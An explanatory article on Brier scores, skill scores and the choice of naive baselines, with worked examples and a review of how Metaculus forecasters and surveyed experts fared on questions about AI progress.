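# Brier skill scores and naive baselines for judging AI forecasts

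## What is a Brier skill score and how is it calculated?

A Brier skill score measures how much more accurate a set of probability forecasts is than a simple reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of the event or the assumption that nothing will change. Weather forecasters devised it to grade statements like "70% chance of rain". Researchers now use the same calculation for forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date, and for forecasts that AI systems make about the world.

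The calculation starts from the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an event coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better, but other scores are hard to interpret on their own. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, asks whether a Brier score of 0.10 over thirty days of rain forecasts is good, and answers that it depends on how often it rained. If it rained on half the days, someone who forecast a 50% chance every day would score 0.25, which is much worse than 0.10. But if it rained on only three days, someone who forecast 10% every day would score 0.09, which is slightly better than 0.10.

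Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, finds that clinical researchers often misinterpret the Brier score, sometimes badly. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, writing about AI forecasting in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, also find the score hard to interpret, because its units are squared probability, which few readers can picture. A skill score does not help with the units, but it does account for how hard the questions were.

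### From Brier score to skill score

For N forecasts p₁, p₂, … and outcomes x₁, x₂, …, the Brier score is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens, since (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 either way. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A 99% forecast receives a penalty of 0.98 if the event does not happen, nearly four times the penalty for a 50% forecast.

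The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared errors for every category, so each rain forecast has one error for "rain" and an equal one for "no rain". His scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5, which still causes confusion when people compare scores from different papers. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for a constant forecast. A constant forecast of 20%, which long-term records might have suggested, would have scored 0.44.

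Brier left those figures side by side. Sanders (1963) turned the comparison into a single number, in a study of short-range forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He took the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the score of a control forecast from climatological records, and expressed it as a percentage of the control's score. In today's notation, with BS_ref for the Brier score of the reference forecast,

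BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref

A forecaster gets a skill score of 1 only by being certain and correct on every question. Zero means the forecaster did exactly as well as the reference, and 0.5 means the forecaster had half the reference's squared error. A negative score means the reference did better, and the score has no lower limit. Brier's forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55 against the constant 30% forecast. On the modern scale both Brier scores are half as large, 0.095 and 0.21, but the skill is still 0.55 because the factor of two cancels.

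Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a score of 1, the maximum, is often unattainable because some uncertainty about the outcome is beyond the forecaster's control. A skill score of 0.4 may therefore be mediocre, or it may be close to the best that the available information allows, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Forecasts of rare events can easily have negative skill. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats this episode as a turning point in the history of forecast verification. In Mason's rounded version of the figures, Finley made about 2,800 forecasts and predicted a tornado in 100 of them. About 50 tornadoes occurred, and he correctly forecast 30, so he made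 90 errors (70 false alarms and 20 misses). Someone who said "no tornado" every time would have made only 50. If we treat Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 0% and 100%, his skill against "never a tornado" is 1 − 90/50 = −0.8. Yet his forecasts were far from worthless, since Mason puts the odds of scoring 30 hits by random guessing at about one in 10³².

### Climatology and persistence

Meteorologists mostly use two reference forecasts, one of which is climatology, the long-run record. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July, for which a climatological forecast might be a smoothed version of all the past Fourth of July maxima. The forecast is the same a day ahead as a year ahead. For a yes-or-no event, it is a single number, the base rate. If the event happens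 with frequency π and the forecaster always says π, the long-run Brier score is π(1 − π). That is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, 0.09 for one in ten and about 0.01 for one in a hundred, so a tiny Brier score on rare events doesn't by itself show skill.

Persistence is the forecast that the present state will continue. For example, if it is raining today, the persistence forecast is that it will rain tomorrow. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson note that persistence is not strictly unskilful, since weather tends to persist, but that any forecasting system should improve on it.

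The same forecasts can show quite different skill against climatology and against persistence. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert evaluated forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, issued in the spring. Because temperature is a quantity, he used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which amounts to a Brier score added up over every possible threshold. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, climatology scored 0.215, and a persistence model based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179. Persistence did better than climatology because European summers were getting warmer, which made the previous summer a better guide than the average of all years. The skill of the forecasts was 0.36 against climatology and 0.23 against persistence.

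### Ten questions about AI milestones

A hypothetical forecaster answers ten questions of the form "will an AI system do this by the end of the year?" She gives a probability of 80% on four and 20% on the other six. Four of the ten resolve Yes.

| Forecast | Questions | Yes | No | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.84 |

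The errors add up to 1.60, and the Brier score is 1.60/10 = 0.16. The skill score then depends on what we divide by.

| Reference forecast | Probability on each question | BS_ref | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Persistence ("no change") | 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

None of the milestones had happened when she made her forecasts, so the persistence baseline assigns 0% to all ten and is entirely wrong on the four that later happened. Her squared error is 60% lower than that of persistence and a third lower than that of the base rate. Forecasters dispute which baseline is fair. The base rate has an advantage over any real competitor because it uses the fact that exactly 40% of the questions resolved Yes, which nobody knew beforehand.

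Measured against the base rate, a forecaster who always says 50% has a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.24 = −0.04, although always saying 40% takes no more insight into any particular question. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no score averaging over separate forecasts, including the Brier score, can both give all constant forecasts the same expected score and reward forecasters most for reporting their true beliefs. They conclude that skill has no unique absolute benchmark, and that rewarding honesty is the property worth keeping.

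Ten questions are also far too few to measure skill reliably. If the one Yes among the 20% forecasts had been a No, her Brier score would have been 0.10, forecasting the new base rate of 30% would have scored 0.21, and her skill score against the base rate would have risen from 0.33 to 0.52. *Forecast verification*, an online guide to the methods, warns that the Brier skill score is unstable in small data sets and needs more forecasts when the event is rarer.

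Dividing one score by the other also introduces a bias. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasting systems with normally distributed errors. With N outcomes, the expected skill of one system against the other, in terms of mean squared error, is 1 − N/(N − 2). It should be zero, but with ten outcomes it is −0.25. He also found a bias in simulations with the Brier score. He prefers to report the difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. In the example, that difference is 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, which is fair to report but means little to a reader who does not also know the 0.24.

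### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes. One may know which events are likelier but state the probabilities badly; another may state them well and know less. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the terms starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the squared difference between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Despite the name, lower values are better. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't influence it.

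In the example, 75% of the events happened when the forecaster said 80%, and 16.7% happened when she said 20%.

- Reliability: 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.75)² + 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.167)² = 0.0017
- Resolution: 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.40)² + 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.40)² = 0.0817
- Uncertainty: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

And 0.0017 − 0.0817 + 0.24 = 0.16, as before. Uncertainty is exactly the Brier score of the base-rate forecast. So when the base rate of the sample serves as the reference, we can put the three terms into the skill formula and get

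BSS = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

which is (0.0817 − 0.0017)/0.24 = 0.33. A forecaster has positive skill on this measure only if she gains more by telling likely events from unlikely ones than she loses by misstating the odds.

Siegert shows why the decomposition holds by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, so that 80% becomes 75% and 20% becomes 16.7%. These recalibrated forecasts have a Brier score of 0.1583. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated one (0.16 − 0.1583), and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated one (0.24 − 0.1583). Better calibration would therefore barely improve our forecaster's score, and to do better she would have to know more about the questions. Zhu and Ebert, who worked on verification at American and Australian weather centres, say that, in general, statistical correction can always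 repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when forecasters use a limited set of probabilities. Analysts have to group forecasts like 0.37 and 0.41 into bins, and the sum then differs slightly from the score.

### Honest forecasts and hedging

Brier had a particular worry in 1950. Under many grading schemes a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by writing down what he thought. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual belief, and the Brier score passes. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is

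q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p, so her expected score is lowest, which is best, when she reports what she believes. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 100% instead, she expects 0.30.

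If the organisers of a contest set the reference score in advance, the skill score is a linear function of the Brier score, so the forecast that minimises the Brier score also maximises the skill score. They might set the reference at 0.25, for a coin flip, or at 0.09, because the event happened one time in ten in the historical record.

Trouble starts when the reference score depends on the outcomes. The worst case arises when somebody computes a separate skill score for every question and averages the results. Let the reference forecast be 10%. Its Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and only 0.01 if it does not. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports p has an expected skill of

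1 − [0.3 × (1 − p)² / 0.81 + 0.7 × p² / 0.01]

The small denominator makes an error in the No case count 81 times as much as an equal error in the Yes case. Setting the derivative of her expected skill to zero gives 70p = 0.370 × (1 − p), so p = 0.370/70.370, or about 0.005. Although she believes the probability is 30%, she maximizes her expected skill, at 0.63, by reporting about 0.5%. Even if 30% is exactly right, reporting it gives her an expected skill of −5.5, far worse than the zero she would get by copying the baseline.

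The usual formula, which divides one average by another, gives forecasters much less reason to misreport their beliefs, but it still gives them some. With the same belief, the same 10% reference and several independent questions of this kind, the best report rises from 0.005 for a single question to about 0.15 for ten and 0.29 for a hundred. In another 1973 paper, *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, Murphy showed that both the per-forecast and the collective skill score are improper. The per-forecast score may encourage considerable hedging, while the collective score generally encourages only a little and is approximately proper from about 100 forecasts upward. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are usually improper even when the underlying score is proper, and they reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is an exception. Using the sample base rate as the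 reference doesn't solve the problem, because it too depends on how the questions turn out.

Kučinskas and colleagues introduced a rescaled score, the Brier Index, which equals one minus the square root of the Brier score, and at first described it as strictly proper. After readers objected, Kučinskas and colleagues published a correction in March 2026 explaining that a proper score stays proper under linear rescaling but may not after taking a square root. In their check, the distortion was already very small with ten independent questions.

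Murphy also raised the possibility of using one rule to elicit forecasts and another to evaluate them. That seems the sensible arrangement for a forecasting contest. The organisers can reward entrants on the plain Brier score, which gives them no reason to report probabilities they don't believe, and calculate the skill score from the pooled scores once the questions have resolved.

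## Which baseline should a forecaster have to beat?

A forecaster should at least beat the best forecast that a simple rule could have produced without any study of the individual questions. Several rules usually qualify, and they use different amounts of information. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Information it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | None | The forecaster knows something, perhaps only that most questions resolve No |
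| Base rate | How often such events have happened | She can tell likely events from unlikely ones |
| Persistence | The present state | She can anticipate some changes |
| Trend | The present state and the recent rate of change | She can anticipate when change will speed up or slow down |
| Market price | Whatever traders or other forecasters know | She knows something the crowd doesn't, or weighs the same evidence better |

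The coin flip is very easy to beat. If one question in ten resolves Yes, someone who answers 10% every time has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64 against the coin flip, without knowing anything about any particular question. Which of the other baselines is harder to beat can vary with the questions. Persistence is hard to beat for things that rarely change, but it did worse than the base rate on the ten AI milestones in the previous section.

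A market price is not really a naive baseline, since people may have put a lot of research into it. The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", which is on average much better than most forecasters, according to the site's *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster can therefore lose to the crowd and still be useful on questions that no crowd has considered.

A forecaster who copies the market price has a skill score of zero against it, but can score well against a weaker baseline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model may find the crowd's forecasts in its training data or search results, so a claim that it matches human forecasters may be circular. The authors propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a model's edge over the crowd. The organisers can then give the model the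 past market prices.

### The most accurate naive method

Murphy (1992) writes in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that meteorologists generally agree the standard of reference should be the most accurate naive method. A less accurate standard would give forecasters credit for what a simple rule already achieves. Researchers had known for about thirty years when climatology beats persistence, and that the best weighted average of the two beats both. Murphy was surprised that this had hardly affected which standard people used.

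Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day has a 75% chance of matching the day before. The climatology forecast is 50% every day, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The persistence forecast is 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. It is wrong a quarter of the time, so it also scores 0.25. The average of the two forecasts is 75% after a wet day and 25% after a dry one, which scores 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 has a skill score of 0.40 against climatology or persistence, but only 0.20 against their average.

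The best weights for mixing climatology and persistence depend on how closely one day's weather resembles the next day's. If r is the correlation between successive values in a series with a stable average, and climatology's mean squared error is set at 1, persistence has an error of 2(1 − r). The best mixture gives persistence a weight of r and has an error of 1 − r². Persistence beats climatology only when r is above 0.5, while the mixture beats both whenever r is between 0 and 1.

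For yes-or-no events, Jolliffe and Stephenson similarly advise requiring a better score than any unskilled forecast could achieve. Alternatively, they suggest avoiding the word "skill" and presenting the scores of different forecasting systems for comparison.

Analysts need to use earlier data to choose the best naive method. If they try twenty simple rules and keep the one that did best on the scored questions, they are using hindsight, because no forecaster could have known in advance which rule to copy.

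### Base rates that nobody knew in advance

A base rate computed from the scored questions also relies on hindsight. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, say that the base rate should ideally come from independent data but is commonly taken from the sample. In small samples, this makes the reference look too accurate and the forecaster look less skilled than she is. For N independent questions with the same true probability π, the sample base rate has an expected Brier score of π(1 − π)(1 − 1/N). With ten questions, that is 10% better than the expected score from forecasting π itself.

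The difference can be larger if the rate has changed. The forecaster's skill on the ten milestones was 0.33 against the sample base rate. If only 20% of similar milestones had happened in earlier years, a reference forecast of 20% would have scored 0.28, and her skill would have been 1 − 0.16/0.28 = 0.43.

Mason objected to climatology for another reason in a 2004 paper that Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss. When climatology is the baseline, many unskilled forecasts have a negative expected skill score, and forecasts with some real skill can score near or below zero. Suppose ten of a hundred events happen. A forecaster gives 60% to twenty of the events, of which six happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four happen. Events in her first group happened six times as often as events in the second, so she can clearly tell more likely events from less likely ones. But her Brier score is 0.098,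 against 0.09 for climatology, which gives her a skill score of −0.09. If she had given 30% to the first group, her skill score would have been 0.11.

Mason proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts themselves, so that no unskilled forecast has a negative expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson reply that a positive score then no longer implies skill. It seems better to keep the base rate as the reference and remember that a negative score may reflect overconfidence rather than ignorance.

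### Mixing unlike questions

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than give each island's usual range of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored forecasts of the probability that the temperature would be above zero. The forecasts had no connection to the day's weather, so their skill should have been zero. But when they pooled the islands, the measured skill rose as they made one island warmer and the other colder, because the pooled base rate stayed at 50%, which was an increasingly poor forecast for either island.

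The same thing can happen with questions about world events. If 50 questions have a 90% base rate and 50 have a 10% base rate, a forecaster who knows only these two rates gets a Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% on every question scores 0.25, so her skill score against that baseline is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, even though she does no better than the base rate within each group.

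Rewording the questions can make this skill disappear. Suppose we reverse the first 50, so that "Will the company release a new model this year?" becomes "Will the company go all year without releasing a new model?" Now all 100 questions have a 10% base rate, the pooled reference scores 0.09, and her skill is zero, although she knows as much as before.

*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a similar problem in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament had hundreds of questions on subjects such as elections, financial markets and infectious disease. An analyst could calculate how often "alternative A" occurred, but the number would mean little, because A was just the first option listed for each question.

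Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group against its own base rate. If analysts need a single number, they can average the groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of forecasts. They should also check that the reference forecast gets a skill score of zero. The choice of method can change the result a lot. For 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts, the equitable threat score, a different skill measure, was about 0.415 when Hamill and Juras pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they averaged over six climate categories.

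Everyone on the planet knows which island they are on, but the groups for world events are harder to choose. It takes some judgement to see that a question about a proposed AI law belongs with bills that usually fail, and that judgement is arguably part of forecasting skill. So the 0.64 is not always false skill, but readers should know how much of a score comes from sorting questions into types.

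Another difficulty is that rare events barely affect the average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves her score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and she gets the better average. The last two columns below add skill scores to this example, calculated first from the pooled Brier scores and then as the average of the two groups' skill scores.

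| Forecaster | Brier score, 50% group | Brier score, 5% group | Overall Brier score | Skill from pooled scores | Average of group skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Averaging the group skills reverses the ranking. Someone who wants warnings of rare disasters may prefer this method, but it is less stable. Among 50 questions with a 5% base rate, we would expect only two or three events, and one surprise could change the group's skill a lot. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that skill in small groups varies widely by chance and that outliers can distort the average.

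### Trends in AI progress

Past frequencies are a good guide when similar events keep happening under similar conditions, but even in weather forecasting, conditions change. Wilks, in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that these US climate outlooks were strongly biased towards cool and dry conditions. The bias seemed clearly related to 1995–98 being warmer and wetter than 1961–90, the period that defined normal conditions.

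The problem is worse for AI progress. Many questions are about when a model will first do something, and an event that has never happened has no past frequency of its own. "No change" is also a poor forecast when test scores rise every few months. A forecaster can beat both baselines just by expecting progress to continue, which takes little insight. If extrapolating the trend would have been the most accurate simple rule, the trend should be the reference by Murphy's standard.

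El Niño researchers already have a baseline of this kind. Knaff and Landsea developed ENSO-CLIPER in 1997 as a "no skill" control for judging more sophisticated models. It combines climatology, persistence and the month-to-month trend. Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues (2004) note that its structure could be modified, and examined how sensitive its skill was to such changes.

That freedom is the main objection to trend baselines. Suppose the best scores on an AI test at the end of four successive years were 10%, 12%, 20% and 40%, and the forecasting question is whether the best score will exceed 55% a year later.

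- A straight line from the first year to the fourth rises by 10 points a year and reaches 50%.
- A straight line from the third year to the fourth rises by 20 points and reaches 60%.
- If the score doubles again, as it did in the last year, it reaches 80%. A year later it would have to reach an impossible 160%.

A trend also needs a margin of error before it can give a probability. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the first line implies a 31% chance of exceeding 55%, and the second a 69% chance. If the score does exceed 55%, the two baselines have Brier scores of 0.48 and 0.10. A forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16, so she beats the first trend and loses to the second. An analyst who chooses the starting year afterwards can therefore choose whether the forecaster beats the baseline. *Do high skill scores mean good forecasts*, a set of meteorology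 lecture slides, puts the choice of skill score or reference strategy at the top of a list of "tricks of the trade".

This is a good reason to fix the trend in advance, but not to return to a baseline that everyone expects to fail. Organisers can publish the formula, starting date and margin of error before the questions open. A trend fixed this way seems the fairest minimum standard for most questions about AI progress. If a market price from the same day exists, it provides a second and usually much harder test.

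### References built into platform scores

Some forecasting platforms build a reference into the score. Metaculus's two main scores are logarithmic scores rather than Brier scores, so they use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident errors even more severely than squaring does. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened would score minus infinity, so the site only accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

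The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question or an equal probability for every option on a multiple-choice question. For questions about quantities, the reference is a flat distribution. On a yes-or-no question the score works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0, and an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not.

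Metaculus calls this flat prior "pretty easy to beat". If one question in ten resolves Yes, someone who always says 10% will score +53 on average. The actual average score on yes-or-no questions was +13 as of November 2023, although that figure counts the time before a forecaster's first prediction as zero.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between her log score and each of the others', using natural logarithms. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40% on a question that resolves Yes, their Peer scores are about 49, 6 and −55.

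| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score | Brier score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | +49 | −0.15 |
| 60% | +26 | +6 | −0.03 |
| 40% | −32 | −55 | +0.17 |

The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Metaculus says these scores compensate for question difficulty, which makes it easier to compare people who answered different questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark for language models, uses a statistical adjustment for the same purpose.

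A positive Peer score doesn't show that someone beat the crowd's combined forecast. In the example, the 60% forecaster gave the median, yet she gets +6 if the question resolves Yes and +14 if it resolves No. The Community Prediction, which is a kind of median, also has a positive Peer score on average. An older Metaculus score, the Relative score, used the median as its reference, so a bot that copied the median always scored 0.

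A reader asked Metaculus whether people could earn endless Baseline points by copying the Community Prediction, and Metaculus said they would get a high score. To discourage copying, it hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses a relative Brier score that compares each forecaster with the community, much as the last column of the table does. According to *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, this score encourages people to forecast only on questions where they think they know more than the community. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe a cruder way to exploit comparisons with other users. A forecaster could make her own forecasts look better by using many puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions.

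A score called a "Brier skill score" may not use a familiar baseline. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the score in a benchmark where AI agents read a replayed stream of news and forecast what happens next. The questions have no fixed list of options, so there is no obvious coin-flip or base-rate baseline. The agent names possible answers and gives each a probability. Its score is one minus the sum of the squared errors on those answers, plus the squared error on the correct answer in that sum if the agent did not name it.

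An agent that abstains has an error of 1 on the correct answer and scores 0. An agent that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1, whereas an ordinary skill score has no lower limit. This score follows the usual formula, with an empty forecast that has a Brier score of 1 as the reference.

Scoring above zero can still be hard. If an agent gives one answer per question, assigns it probability p, and is right a fraction a of the time, its average score is 2ap − p². An agent that is right a quarter of the time can score at most about 0.06, by assigning 25%, and it does worse than abstaining if it assigns more than 50%.

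## Have human forecasters beaten naive baselines on questions about AI progress?

Human forecasters have usually beaten a coin flip on questions about AI progress, and on fast-rising benchmarks they have also beaten a forecast of "no change". It is less clear whether they have beaten the base rate. In the one tournament below that included a trend baseline, forecasters did not beat it, although only some of the questions were about AI.

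### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023, readers of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a forum post about forecasts of artificial general intelligence, discussed a remark that such forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance". One reader, Gabriel Mukobi, asked what "chance" meant, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years seemed obviously worse than the Metaculus forecast.

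The same month, another participant, Vasco Grilo, supported the complaint with Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.237 on questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

In a reply published on 30 May 2023, Metaculus objected that the 0.237 came from only one of its AI categories. It pooled four of them, which gave 64 yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users) and 88 questions about quantities or dates (13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users). Metaculus scored both the Community Prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and then makes the combined forecast more extreme. The skill scores in this table are calculated from its figures.

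| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 quantity questions | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Metaculus concluded that both forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines". They beat the two baselines in the table, but those are the weakest available.

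### Did the community beat the base rate?

Forecasting the sample base rate on every question gives a Brier score worse than the Community Prediction's 0.207 only if that rate is between about 29% and 71%. The Community Prediction therefore had positive skill against this baseline only if between 19 and 45 of the 64 questions resolved Yes. Metaculus did not report how many did.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found that the Community Prediction did slightly worse than a naive baseline on 41 questions about whether a development would occur by a given date. Eleven of the developments (27%) occurred, so forecasting 27% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.196. The Community Prediction, taken a quarter of the way through each question's life, scored 0.203, a skill of −0.03. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would occur. If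 the forecasts were right and the questions independent, there was only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. Dillon treats this as only weak evidence of a bias towards expecting fast progress, because one slowdown in AI could affect many questions at once.

In Grilo's sample the share was higher, at 36.5%, and forecasting that share every time would have given a Brier score of 0.232. If the share among Metaculus's 64 questions was between 27% and 36.5%, the Community Prediction's skill against the base rate was between −0.05 and 0.11, and the Metaculus Prediction's was between 0.07 and 0.21. The Metaculus Prediction, which is weighted, therefore probably beat the base rate, but the Community Prediction, a plain median, may not have.

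However, forecasters could not have known these shares beforehand. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, April 2023) tests a base rate that they could have calculated. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts (s + 1)/(n + 2) if s of n earlier questions in the same categories resolved Yes. This rule scored 0.248 on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. Relative to the rule, the Community Prediction had a skill of 0.15 on AI questions and 0.49 on all questions, although the two were not scored on exactly the same sets. This supports Metaculus on the narrow point that its users beat a simple count of past questions. It also confirms that they did much worse on AI than on other subjects.

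Surveyed experts have a similar record. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do various tasks. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of 32 tasks had become feasible, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts' median forecasts. Their skill score is 0.16 against forecasting 50% for every task, but only 0.02 against forecasting the base rate of 31%.

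Rethink Priorities also compared the experts with altered versions of their own forecasts:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

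The shuffled version is the most informative, even though it is a single random draw, because it keeps the experts' general optimism but removes their knowledge of which tasks were easier. The experts did have some of this knowledge, since four of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24. But the analysis scored those 24 as 10% forecasts, which was too low, and this cancelled nearly all the benefit. The scores were too low partly because the scoring method rounded down. For example, it counted an expert median of 10% after three years and 50% after ten as 10% after five and a half.

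The result also depends on a few judgement calls. After a reader objected, the analyst changed the verdicts on two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining game moves, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21 and lowered the skill against the base rate from about 0.12 to 0.02. The same reader suspected that the experts had been lucky, because respondents to a 2022 survey had expected several milestones to take about five years, and ChatGPT reached them within months.

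Some predictions about AI come without probabilities, which makes skill even harder to measure. In July 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, graded 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions and counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its editors say a coin flip is not a fair benchmark because most of the predictions concern events with a low base rate. A 53% hit rate on such events could show considerable skill, but calculating how much requires knowing how often comparable events happen.

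### How much can 64 questions show?

Metaculus ran a simulation to see how much luck could affect its score. It assumed that each of the 64 questions resolved Yes with a probability equal to the average Community Prediction, and drew new outcomes many times. The forecasts were therefore perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but they still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no skill, for example by saying 50% before every toss of a fair coin. Metaculus was therefore wrong to argue that if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the community was near chance. The simulation does show that a score of 0.207 is not evidence of poor calibration, and that a score from 64 questions is imprecise.

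A simple example shows how imprecise a Brier score from few questions can be. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says either 30% or 70% on every question. Her Brier score on each question is either 0.09 or 0.49, and her expected average is 0.21. With 64 independent questions, her average will fall between about 0.165 and 0.255 95% of the time. With 13 questions, the range is about 0.11 to 0.31. The range is wider if the questions are related.

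These ranges matter for Grilo's most striking figures, the scores at different times before resolution. Metaculus's headline scores are averages over the whole time a question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been almost obvious. Grilo looked up how earlier forecasts scored.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction, all subjects |
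|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

The Community Prediction on AI was no better than a coin flip a year ahead. Over the same rows, the Metaculus Prediction appears to get more accurate the further ahead it forecasts, which is implausible because AI should be no easier to forecast a year ahead than a month ahead. The rows cover different questions, since only long-running ones have year-ahead forecasts, and Grilo notes that these tend to resolve Yes less often. The three-year row is a single question, on which the community was off by 54 percentage points and the Metaculus Prediction by about 8. The community's drop to coin-flip level may be real, but 13 questions are too few to establish it.

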